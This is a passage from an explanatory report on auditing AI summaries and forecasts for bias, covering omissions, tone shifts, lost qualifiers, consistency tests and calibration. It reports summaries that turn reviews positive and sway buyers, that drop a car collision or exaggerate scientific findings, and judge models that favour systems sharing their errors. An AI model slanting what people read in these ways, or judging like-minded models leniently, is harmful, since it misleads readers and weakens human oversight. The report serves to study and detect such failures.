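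The estimate depends on accurate importance ratings. If the raters undervalue diplomacy, they will label some important talks as minor, and the regression will understate the system's bias against diplomacy. Imprecise ratings can have the opposite effect. If diplomatic facts really are less important on average and the ratings capture this only roughly, the coefficient for diplomacy will include part of that difference and overstate the bias. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the imprecision but not a bias the raters share.

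The feature may also be a proxy for something else. For example, diplomatic facts might contain more names or more hedged language, and the system might be avoiding those instead. The auditor can settle this with a matched pair if they can rewrite a fact so that only the suspected feature changes.

### Changes of tone

A summary can keep a fact and still play it down. One measurable sign of this is a framing shift, a change of tone between a source and its summary. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases.

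That figure comes from the latest version of the paper. The first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gave 21.86%. The difference comes from two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which the researchers added after a peer reviewer asked about them. The first eight figures in the table average 21.86%, and all twelve average 26.42%.

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews |
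| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

Some of these shifts are probably labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, its labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed the tone. Three of the six models had rates no higher than that on reviews. The true rate of false changes is probably lower, because some customers' stars don't match their words, and the model may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way. Still, unless that rate is measured, the differences between models are more informative than the overall rate of change.

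One of the paper's examples shows how debatable a label can be. A customer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful, complains about its storage and battery, says he still enjoys it most of the time, and ends by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary kept some of the praise, including that he had enjoyed the tablet, but left out that he still enjoys it most of the time. Even so, a reader could reasonably call the review itself negative, because the customer was disappointed and returned the tablet.

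Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects readers. They showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios, and asked whether they would buy the products. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said yes in 52% of cases after the original reviews and in 84% after the summaries. The paper's "32% more likely" is a difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60%, based on the exact figures of 52.3% and 83.7% in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

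The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the result applies only to summaries of that kind. These were rare among the four original models. About 4% of review summaries moved up to positive, while between 7% and 23% moved down from positive to neutral or negative. If downward shifts put buyers off as much as upward ones attract them, these models would reduce sales overall. The experiment shows that a framing shift can change a decision, so the shifts are worth counting.

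The paper's other measure is whether a summary over-uses the opening of its source. The researchers split each source into thirds and calculated how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. They counted the opening as over-used if the first third's similarity exceeded the middle third's by more than 0.05. This happened in 10.12% of cases in the latest version of the paper, up from 5.94% in the first, and the two added models again account for the rise. The researchers assumed that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer who oversaw the paper's assessment disagreed, writing that "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization." The objection is right, and the fact-level model avoids the problem because its position term compares early and late facts that people rated equally important.

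### Lost qualifiers

UC San Diego's announcement opens by saying that customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary, and mentions only further down that the researchers picked extreme cases. Language models often leave such qualifiers out. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. In Technology Networks' *Your Favorite AI Chatbot Might Be Exaggerating Scientific Findings*, Peters describes the changes they looked for. For example, a model might turn a statement that 75% of Dutch students with obsessive-compulsive disorder struggle with attention deficits into one about students with the disorder in general, or change "drug X was effective" to "drug X is effective".

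When summarising research, some models overgeneralised in up to 73% of cases. According to Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025), summaries by the older GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. ChatGPT-4o's summaries were nine times as likely, and Llama 3.3's were 39 times as likely. Ratios can easily be large when the originals rarely generalise, so the 73% better shows how common the problem was. Claude models produced the most faithful summaries. All ten models are now at least a generation old, but the newer ones in the study were often worse than the older, so an auditor shouldn't assume that later releases fixed this.

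Overgeneralising falls between an omission and a false statement. A strict faithfulness checker would flag it because the source supports only a narrower claim, but a lenient one might pass it as close enough. The auditor can avoid this disagreement by listing each qualifier as a separate fact, such as "the trial included only men". She can then estimate a coefficient for qualifiers, as for any other feature. A strongly negative coefficient would mean that the system tends to leave out the limits of a finding, which is a serious fault in a summary for doctors.

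Telling a system to be careful does not reliably help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that instructions to stay faithful and avoid inaccuracies made generalised conclusions about twice as likely. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama-3-8B not to omit any part of a review or alter its sentiment, framing shifts went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and over-use of the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. *Remembered as Brief* tested a one-line instruction on five models, with a stored note that the user was anxious and liked brevity. For Gemini, unacknowledged omissions fell from 54% to 5%, but critical information was still missing 58% of the time, down from 68%. The instruction mostly made the models disclose omissions, which is useful to a reader who will then ask for the rest, but it changed the selection itself much less.

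### A collision that the summaries left out

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno gave ChatGPT and Gemini two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words. Each model summarised each clip five times, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed beforehand, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*.

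A word limit can't explain the omission, since the summaries ran to about 305 words and a collision takes one sentence to report. But the models may have failed to detect the collision, so the study doesn't show that they treated it as unimportant. One summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road, and others described vehicles that weren't there, which suggests that the models misread the video. An auditor can be sure that a system received the facts in a written source, but with video or audio she has to check that it detected them, for instance by asking it directly whether the car hit anyone. The sample is also small, since all 20 summaries are of two almost identical clips, which amount to one scene.

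Asking separately for the important points can help an auditor tell whether a system lacks a missing fact or dropped it. *Remembered as Brief* tried this as a remedy. The model first listed what the user must know, without seeing the stored note about the user, and then wrote the simple answer. Missing critical information fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek, so the models could supply many of the missing points but had left them out while shortening.

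The other half of Sim, Eiger and Kohno's study suggests that a false summary can mislead human checkers. People watched one of the clips, read a summary a day or two later, and then said whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. When the summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% when it named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had inserted the errors into the summaries, so the experiment tested false details, not omissions. Believing that an AI wrote the summary hardly helped. TecnoAndroid reports that among people given the wrong sign, 46.3% answered correctly if they thought software wrote the summary and 43.4% if they thought a person did.

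An auditor who reads the summary first and then relies on her memory of the source may therefore miss what is wrong with the summary. Raters should list and rate the facts before they see any summary, and should have the source open when they mark which facts survived. The same applies to supervisors who approve summaries. In The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026), Eiger says she worries about police departments using video summaries without rigorous testing. An officer who approves such a summary from memory is a weak safeguard.

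### Sampling what was discarded

Rating every fact in every source soon becomes too much work. Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts millions of documents for a court case into relevant and irrelevant piles. They can't read the whole irrelevant pile, so they draw a random sample from it and count how many of the sampled documents are relevant. This is called an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

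The same test works for facts. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a month of summaries kept 1,000 facts and dropped 3,000, and that raters consider 380 of the kept facts essential. The auditor draws 300 of the dropped facts at random, and the raters call 12 of them essential, an elusion rate of 4%. Even this low rate means that about 120 of the 3,000 dropped facts were essential, so the summaries lost about 120 of 500 essential facts, or 24%. Allowing for sampling error, the elusion rate is between roughly 2.3% and 6.9%, and the loss between 15% and 35%. If the raters had found no essential facts in the sample, the system could still have lost some. A rule of thumb sets the upper limit on the elusion rate at 3 divided by the sample size, which here is 1%, or up to 30 lost essential facts.

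Elusion rates can mislead an auditor who is comparing how a system treats two kinds of fact. In the earlier example, the system dropped 24 of 60 important diplomatic facts, or 40%, but only 24 of 120 important military ones, or 20%. Yet the elusion rate was 18% for diplomatic facts (24 of 136 dropped) and 33% for military facts (24 of 72 dropped). The diplomatic rate was lower because the system also dropped many more minor diplomatic facts. To detect a tilt, the auditor has to divide the number of important facts dropped by the number of important facts in the sources, not by the total number dropped.

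The raters should also see a mix of kept and dropped facts, without knowing which is which. If they know that the system dropped every fact they see, they may go looking for mistakes, or trust the system and find none.

### Hindsight

An auditor who scores omissions by what later proved important is using knowledge that wasn't available when the brief was written. If an attack follows, leaving out the cancelled leave looks like a blunder, but it may not have looked like one beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of past events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an outcome thought it more foreseeable from the description, and they changed their views about which facts were relevant. This happened even when the outcome he gave them was false.

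An auditor who scores omissions after the event will make the same mistake, blaming the system for dropping details that pointed to what happened and excusing it for dropping those that pointed elsewhere. A system that plays up every sign of an attack would do well in a review that covers only attacks, because the review would not count false alarms.

The best protection is to collect the importance ratings when the brief is written, before anyone knows the outcome. For older briefs, the auditor needs raters who don't know what happened. Such raters can be found for an obscure border dispute but not for a famous war, which they may recognize even if the names are changed. A language model is a poor substitute if its training data includes the outcome, because the auditor can't be sure that telling it to ignore the outcome will work.

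Outcomes can still help the auditor if she counts the build-ups that didn't end in an attack as well as those that did. Suppose that governments cancelled army leave before 60% of the build-ups that ended in an attack and 20% of those that didn't. Cancelled leave is then three times as common when an attack follows as when none does, so a brief that estimates the chance of an attack should usually mention it, whatever happened in the case at hand. The auditor needs a record of both kinds of build-up, much like the record needed to test a brief's probabilities against events.

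### Who decides what was important?

Hundreds of reports contain thousands of facts, so an auditor will want a language model to do the scoring, but that model may share the prior she is testing for. A reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper raised this objection to the use of GPT-4o-mini as judge, comparing it to asking people to proofread their own writing. The researchers replied that the judge was a different and more powerful model than the summarisers, and that it agreed with star ratings 92% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that it can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but not that it would detect a slant it shares with the summarisers. The interviews also have no star ratings to check the judge against.

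A prior shared by the rater and the system can reverse the audit's finding. In the invented example, the system dropped 24 important diplomatic facts. Suppose the rater is a model with the same prior against diplomacy, and it labels 20 of those 24 as minor. The system would then seem to have dropped only 4 of 40 important diplomatic facts, or 10%, compared with 20% of the military ones, and the auditor would report a slight preference for diplomacy.

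There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would coincide only a third of the time on questions with three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble the judge's own. Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it doesn't measure how far models agree about what to leave out.

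Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* gives the results for each model in the small collision study. ChatGPT omitted 52.1% of the central details and Gemini 51.1%. Only one of the 20 summaries mentioned the collision, so at least nine of each model's ten left it out. An auditor who compared the two models' summaries would have found that they agreed on the worst omission. But the comparison would have revealed many of the critical inaccuracies, which appeared in 30% of ChatGPT's summaries and all of Gemini's. Cross-model auditing, in which one developer's model checks another's, is therefore useful for finding faults peculiar to one system, but agreement between the models is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

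Adding judges helps less than it seems for the same reason. If two judges each miss 20% of important omissions and their errors are independent, together they will miss 4% of them. If the second judge misses half of the omissions that the first misses, together they will miss 10%.

Human raters have priors too, but the auditor can choose people whose priors differ, and she can ask them to explain their ratings. She could have diplomats and military analysts rate the same facts, then fit the model separately with each group's ratings. If the coefficient for diplomacy is clearly negative both times, the finding doesn't depend on either group's view of what matters. If it is negative only with the diplomats' ratings, she has found a disagreement about importance, and whoever commissioned the brief has to settle it.

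People are also slow and expensive, so it makes sense to use them where the prior does most harm. A model can do much of the work of checking whether a summary mentions the talks, since that is mostly a matter of matching two texts. But people should decide whether the talks were important, because that is the judgment under test. If there are too many facts for people to rate them all, they can rate a random sample of each kind, and the auditor can compare their ratings with the model's. Suppose the model rates 30% of the sampled diplomatic facts as important and the people rate 40% as important, while both rate 50% of the military facts as important. The model then undervalues diplomacy by ten percentage points relative to the people, and the auditor can correct for this in the facts that only the model rated.

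## Can a tilt be found in a brief's probabilities before the outcome is known?

An auditor can find some tilts before the outcome is known by checking whether a system's probabilities agree with each other. If a system puts the chance of an attack at 56%, it should put the chance of no attack at 44%. If it puts that chance at 60% instead, at least one of the figures is wrong, whether or not an attack happens. The test needs no record of outcomes, so the auditor can run it on the day a brief arrives. However, a system can pass the test with figures that are consistent but all wrong.

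### Asking the question both ways

The auditor picks a scenario and asks for the chance of success. In a separate run she asks for the chance of failure, because a system that sees both questions can get the second answer by subtracting the first from 100. She repeats each question several times, averages the answers and calculates the signed gap:

gap = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

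Suppose the system says 70% for success and 15% for failure. The answers sum to 85, so the gap is −15. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) introduces its test with the same two figures, for a startup. Its formula, success − (100 − failure), is equivalent, and it treats a positive result as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By that convention, the system is pessimistic about the startup even though it rates success as much more likely than failure.

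That label is hard to defend, because these answers make success nearly five times as likely as failure. The first answer puts the chance of success at 70%, and the second implies 85%. A low sum means that the system gives too little probability to whichever outcome it is asked about. A pessimistic system would give success a low probability, such as 30% for success and 70% for failure, and those answers have a gap of zero. The formula only adds the two answers, so it can't distinguish pessimism from this error. A system that answered 15% for success and 70% for failure would also score −15.

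The gap shows how far an estimate moves when someone reverses the question, but only if the two outcomes cover every possibility. A startup may survive for years without clearly succeeding or failing, and the missing 15 points could be a sensible estimate of the chance of that. OptimismBench avoids this problem by using pairs such as "passes the exam" and "does not pass the exam".

### Sixteen models and sixty scenarios

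Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, product launches and exercise routines. They put both questions to 16 models from eight developers, five to ten times each. Every model's average gap differed significantly from zero. The paper classes fourteen models as optimistic because their gaps were positive, the largest being +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. It classes the other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), as pessimistic.

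One scenario is weak evidence of a model's average gap. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. These add up to 92%, a gap of −8 points from 100%, although the model's average gap over all 60 scenarios was +10.0.

Cho and Koshiyama also report average answers to each question for six of the models, from a smaller pilot. The last column of the table is a further calculation from their figures, which averages each model's stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by its answer about failure.

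| Model | Success | Failure | Gap | Average chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Sonnet rates success about as highly as Haiku and Gemini Pro do, yet the paper calls Sonnet pessimistic and the other two optimistic. GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet differ mainly in how readily they assign a high probability to either outcome. Cho and Koshiyama notice this in GPT-5.4-mini and call its pattern "compound overclaim", but they still list the model as optimistic.

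The gap can still matter a great deal to a reader. With GPT-5.4-mini's averages, a brief on the prospects of success would give a 57% chance of success, while a brief on the risk of failure would imply a 44% chance. In Directive 203's vocabulary, success would be "likely" in the first brief and "unlikely" in the second.

Fifteen further items stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants. The gap was zero for every model on these items. So the models can subtract from 100, and the gap appears when they have to supply the base rate themselves. Anyone who commissions a brief and knows the base rate should include it. These items were easy, though, because the text contained the answer, and they don't show that a model would correctly combine a stated base rate with new evidence.

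Warning the model about optimism helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its 10-point gap. That comparison is imprecise because the gap comes from adding two estimates. If both fell by 3.6 points, the gap shrank by about 7. They tested the warning on only one model.

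### Noise and wording

Random variation also produces gaps. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it nearly 1,600 forecasting questions and their negations. On single runs, the probabilities for a question and its negation typically summed to about 22 points above or below 100%. Averaging ten runs of each question cut the squared gap by 76%. If the runs vary independently, noise made up about 85% of the squared gap on single runs, and the lasting gap is nearer 8 points.

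Other systems are more consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The probabilities it gave for a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, about five times as much as run-to-run variation would produce.

Li, He and Li asked neutral questions about which of three labels fits a text, so there was nothing to be optimistic about. Jev's average gap was still +5.4, so a positive gap needn't come from optimism. They also tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its gap was also +5.4 when it wrote out its probabilities, but −26.4 when the researchers read the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word. An auditor should therefore test the probabilities in the form the brief's reader sees.

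Reversing a question also changes its wording, which can affect the answer by itself. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that changing the form of a negation, as from "incorrect" to "not correct", moved accuracy by up to 64 points on questions with the same meaning. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a Google model from 2022 gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". The auditor can control for this by also rewording the original question without reversing it. If that moves the answer as much as the reversal does, she has found sensitivity to wording.

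### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama tested whether post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects the gap. They compared eleven open models with their own versions from before post-training. The gap fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models. It rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models and by 53.5 points in the one Gemma model. It fell by 2.8 points in the one Mistral model, but the earlier version of that model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time.

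A fall didn't always bring a model closer to consistency. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, but Qwen3-4B went from +0.4 to −15.5.

Each pair shares its architecture and original training, so this is good evidence that post-training can change the gap a lot. The evidence that each family has its own direction is weaker. If both directions were equally likely, the gap would rise in all four Llama models by chance one time in sixteen. Models from one family also share much of their training, so they aren't independent trials.

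### The answer to an empty question

Another probe gives a model a question with no content. Like AI Forensics' ambiguous pronouns, the question contains no evidence, so the default answer shows the model's prior.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) describes the procedure. The auditor shows the model two worked examples, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", then a third whose question is just "N/A". She reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, repeats this with other empty inputs and averages the results. If she can't access those probabilities, she could run the prompt many times and count the answers.

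Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 75% on the empty question (odds of 3 to 1) and 60% on a real one (1.5 to 1). Dividing the second odds by the first gives 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%. The content of the real question therefore moved the model towards "No", even though it still answered "Yes".

Zhao and colleagues proposed this correction in 2021 to make models more accurate. Later researchers replaced the empty input with something closer to the real task. According to Hasan and colleagues, Fei and colleagues used words from the task's subject in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues used the average answer to a batch of real questions in 2024. Bhatt and Ivanova average over 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often. Their correction raised one small Llama model's accuracy on a set of reading questions from 59% to 88%, so the model's default had been overriding many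 answers it could otherwise have got right.

Newer models also have default answers. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and most tended to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the logic. The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "Yes" is right and questions where "No" is right, then used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores zero instead of 50%. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on this measure.

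A default measured on an empty question may not apply to a real one. When Bhatt and Ivanova used empty inputs to correct the same small Llama model on four-option humanities questions, accuracy fell by 10 points. Their own corrections also rarely carried over, working nearly as well in about 10% of cases after a change of prompt or model and in 22% after a change of dataset. To check for this problem, *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) counts a default as deep only if the model gives the same answer in at least 20 of 30 runs and still gives it after reframing.

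A preference for the word "Yes" can also be mistaken for a belief about attacks. To get closer to the belief itself, the auditor can give the system its usual instructions and a report with no relevant evidence, then ask for the chance of an attack and, separately, the chance of no attack. Answers of 30% and 70% would suggest a prior of 30%, while answers of 60% and 60% would mostly show a lean towards high numbers.

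### Consistent and still wrong

Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 60% and the chance of no attack at 40%, when attacks have followed only 20% of comparable build-ups. The system passes because its answers sum to 100%, even though its estimate for an attack is three times the base rate. A system that added 20 points to the chance of every good outcome and took 20 from every bad one would be optimistic, but its gap would also be zero.

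A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 15% chance of not happening, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 15 points whatever the true probability is, so at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more. Consistency tests can therefore detect some tilts, but they can't show that a system has none.

Yuan and colleagues found that making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. When they asked GPT-5.1 to revise groups of related forecasts to agree with each other, the inconsistencies disappeared, but the forecasts' Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and what happened, became about 4% worse. When they instead moved each group to the nearest consistent set of numbers, the score improved by about 3%. They also cite earlier work in which more consistent forecasters tended to be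 more accurate, so a consistency score may help in choosing between systems.

Many systems will pass some of these checks anyway. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) rated most models excellent on tests such as whether they gave bitcoin a lower chance of exceeding $220,000 than of exceeding $200,000.

### From direct questions to briefs

A result from direct questions may not carry over to a brief written in prose. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each model would recommend acting or not acting, and how significant the opportunities and risks were. They scored the answers with the same formula. Six of the seven models were negative on recommendations, and all were positive on significance. Llama 3.3-70B scored +13.1 on probabilities, −69.6 on recommendations and +36.6 on significance. A model's score on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide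 to its score on another. These differences don't show inconsistency, since an opportunity and a risk can both be significant and the ratings needn't sum to 100.

An auditor of briefs should therefore run the test on briefs. She can give the system the same report in separate runs, asking in some for a brief on whether an attack is coming and in others for a brief on whether the border will stay quiet. After several runs of each, she checks whether the two average probabilities add up to 100%. If the briefs express probabilities only in words, she will catch only large gaps. Calling both an attack and a quiet border "likely" is inconsistent, because each then has a probability of at least 55%. But if one is "likely" and the other "unlikely", the underlying figures could add up to anything from 75% to 125%.

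## Can later events show that the prior was wrong?

If an auditor has recorded enough of a system's probabilities, later events can show that they are too high or too low. Comparing them with outcomes can catch a wrong base rate, which a consistency test such as OptimismBench can miss. But a gap between forecasts and outcomes can also arise because the system misread its evidence or used slanted sources, or because the outcomes are misleading, so it doesn't prove that the prior was wrong.

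### Keeping the record

On the day a brief appears, the auditor saves each judgement's exact wording, probability and date, along with the sources the system used and the model version. She also writes down how she will decide whether the predicted event happened. For example, an attack counts if one country's troops cross the border in force by 31 March, according to either of two named news agencies. After the deadline, she marks the forecast 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

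She has to include every forecast, not just the known mistakes that Pfaff's after-action reviews would start from. If she sets the rule for what counts as an attack in advance, she doesn't have to decide afterwards whether a border skirmish was one, when hindsight could influence her as it influences people who judge omissions.

Many briefs state their forecasts only in words, so the auditor can ask several readers who don't know the outcome to assign a probability to each forecast, and average their answers. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) builds on earlier work by Lehner and colleagues, who had analysts do this with forecasts from strategic intelligence assessments.

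### Offset and slope

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency with which the events happen. The auditor can measure departures from it by fitting a line on the log-odds scale:

logit P(event) = a + b × logit(stated p)

"Logit" means log-odds, and P(event) is how often events happen when the system states a probability of p. A perfectly calibrated system has a = 0 and b = 1.

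The offset, a, moves every estimate up or down. If b is 1, the true odds are e^a times the stated odds at every level. A wrong prior would produce this pattern, because in the odds form of Bayes' rule an error in the prior odds multiplies the final odds by the same factor whatever the evidence is. A slope, b, below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme and the system is overconfident, while a slope above 1 means it is too cautious.

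Suppose that 200 briefs each give an event a 30% chance and that 36 of the events happen, or 18%. With b fixed at 1, the offset is:

a = logit(0.18) − logit(0.30) = −1.52 + 0.85 = −0.67

Since e^−0.67 is 0.51, the stated odds were about twice as high as they should have been. If 30% had been right, the auditor would expect 60 events, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 6.5. The actual number is 24 lower, or about 3.7 standard deviations, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

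If she has only 20 briefs and 4 events happen, the frequency is 20%, which is nearly as far from 30% as before, but z is only about 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 18% when the stated rate is 30%, she needs roughly 100 briefs, which would take about two years at one a week.

These figures treat the briefs as independent. If the 200 briefs cover only 40 crises, five briefs on each, and outcomes within a crisis correlate at 0.5, the sample is equivalent to 67 independent briefs and z falls to 2.1. One event can also affect many crises. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a presidential election that influences most of the questions in a test, and recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods.

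The auditor can't estimate the slope from the first 200 briefs because they all give a probability of 30%. Suppose the auditor collects another 200 that give 70%. If 54% of those events happen, the offset is again −0.67 and the slope is 1, so the system overestimates the probability of events at both levels. If 82% happen, the offset is 0 and the slope is 1.8, so the system has no tilt, but its probabilities are too close to 50%.

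### An intelligence unit that kept score

The best-known human precedent is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), a study of the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the division's 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division coded what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

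The analysts made 2,315 unconditional forecasts and put numbers on 1,943 of them. About 80% of those were worded clearly enough for the experts to settle the outcome. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts left, so an auditor should expect to lose about a third of what she collects. The losses don't seem to explain the good results. The Brier score was 0.074, and it rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases with middling values, and to 0.097 when they instead treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%.

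The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. The average forecast was within a percentage point of the share of events that happened, so the forecasts were not too high or too low overall. But the analysts were too cautious, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that translated verbal forecasts such as "likely" into numbers, again found good calibration and too much caution. It found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

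Mandel and Barnes corrected the caution with a formula equivalent to the recalibration model with a = 0 and b = 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92%. The typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also warn that readers who have learned to adjust for a cautious source may keep adjusting after the numbers have been corrected.

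Tilts in opposite directions can average to zero. Some of the Canadian forecasts were about things happening and others about things not happening, so the average would show a tilt if an analyst overestimated the chances of both wars and peace deals, but not if the analyst overestimated wars and underestimated peace deals. An auditor should therefore phrase all the forecasts on a topic in the same direction, such as the chance of an attack, and fit the model to each topic separately.

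### Warnings without probabilities

Some systems only warn or stay silent, so there is no stated probability to recalibrate. The auditor can instead count hits (attacks that followed a warning) and false alarms (warnings about build-ups that came to nothing). Suppose one system warns before 80% of attacks and during about 20% of harmless build-ups, and another warns before 60% of attacks and during about 8% of harmless build-ups. The second system misses twice as many attacks, but it may be just as good at telling dangerous build-ups from harmless ones.

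Signal detection theory separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the threshold, which is how much evidence a system needs before it warns. The simplest version assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of build-up. If z() converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

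| System | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| second | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |

The systems are almost equally sensitive, but the second needs stronger evidence before it warns. Under this model, a system starts to warn when the natural logarithm of the evidence ratio reaches c × d′. For the second system that is 0.96, or a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

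Either a low prior or a greater weight on false alarms could explain this threshold. A system that weights false alarms and missed attacks equally would require evidence of 2.6 to 1 if its prior was 28%. A system with a prior of 50% would require the same evidence if it weighted false alarms 2.6 times as heavily as missed attacks. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to set the weights in the system's instructions or ask it for probabilities.

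Thresholds can also change while sensitivity stays the same. Mandel and Barnes refer to "accountability ping-pong", in which intelligence services respond to criticism by changing how readily they accept false alarms and misses. If a developer makes a system warn more readily after a missed attack, its hit rate will rise, and an auditor who doesn't also count false alarms may mistake this for an improvement.

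### Errors that models share

Outcomes can reveal a wrong prior that several models share, which comparing the models with each other can't do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read the question and some background and gave one probability. Spiro calculated each model's signed error, which is the probability minus 1 if the event happened and the probability itself if it didn't.

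All three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. If the questions were independent, chance would rarely produce an average error above 4 points. The models seem to start with too high a prior for events that people ask about.

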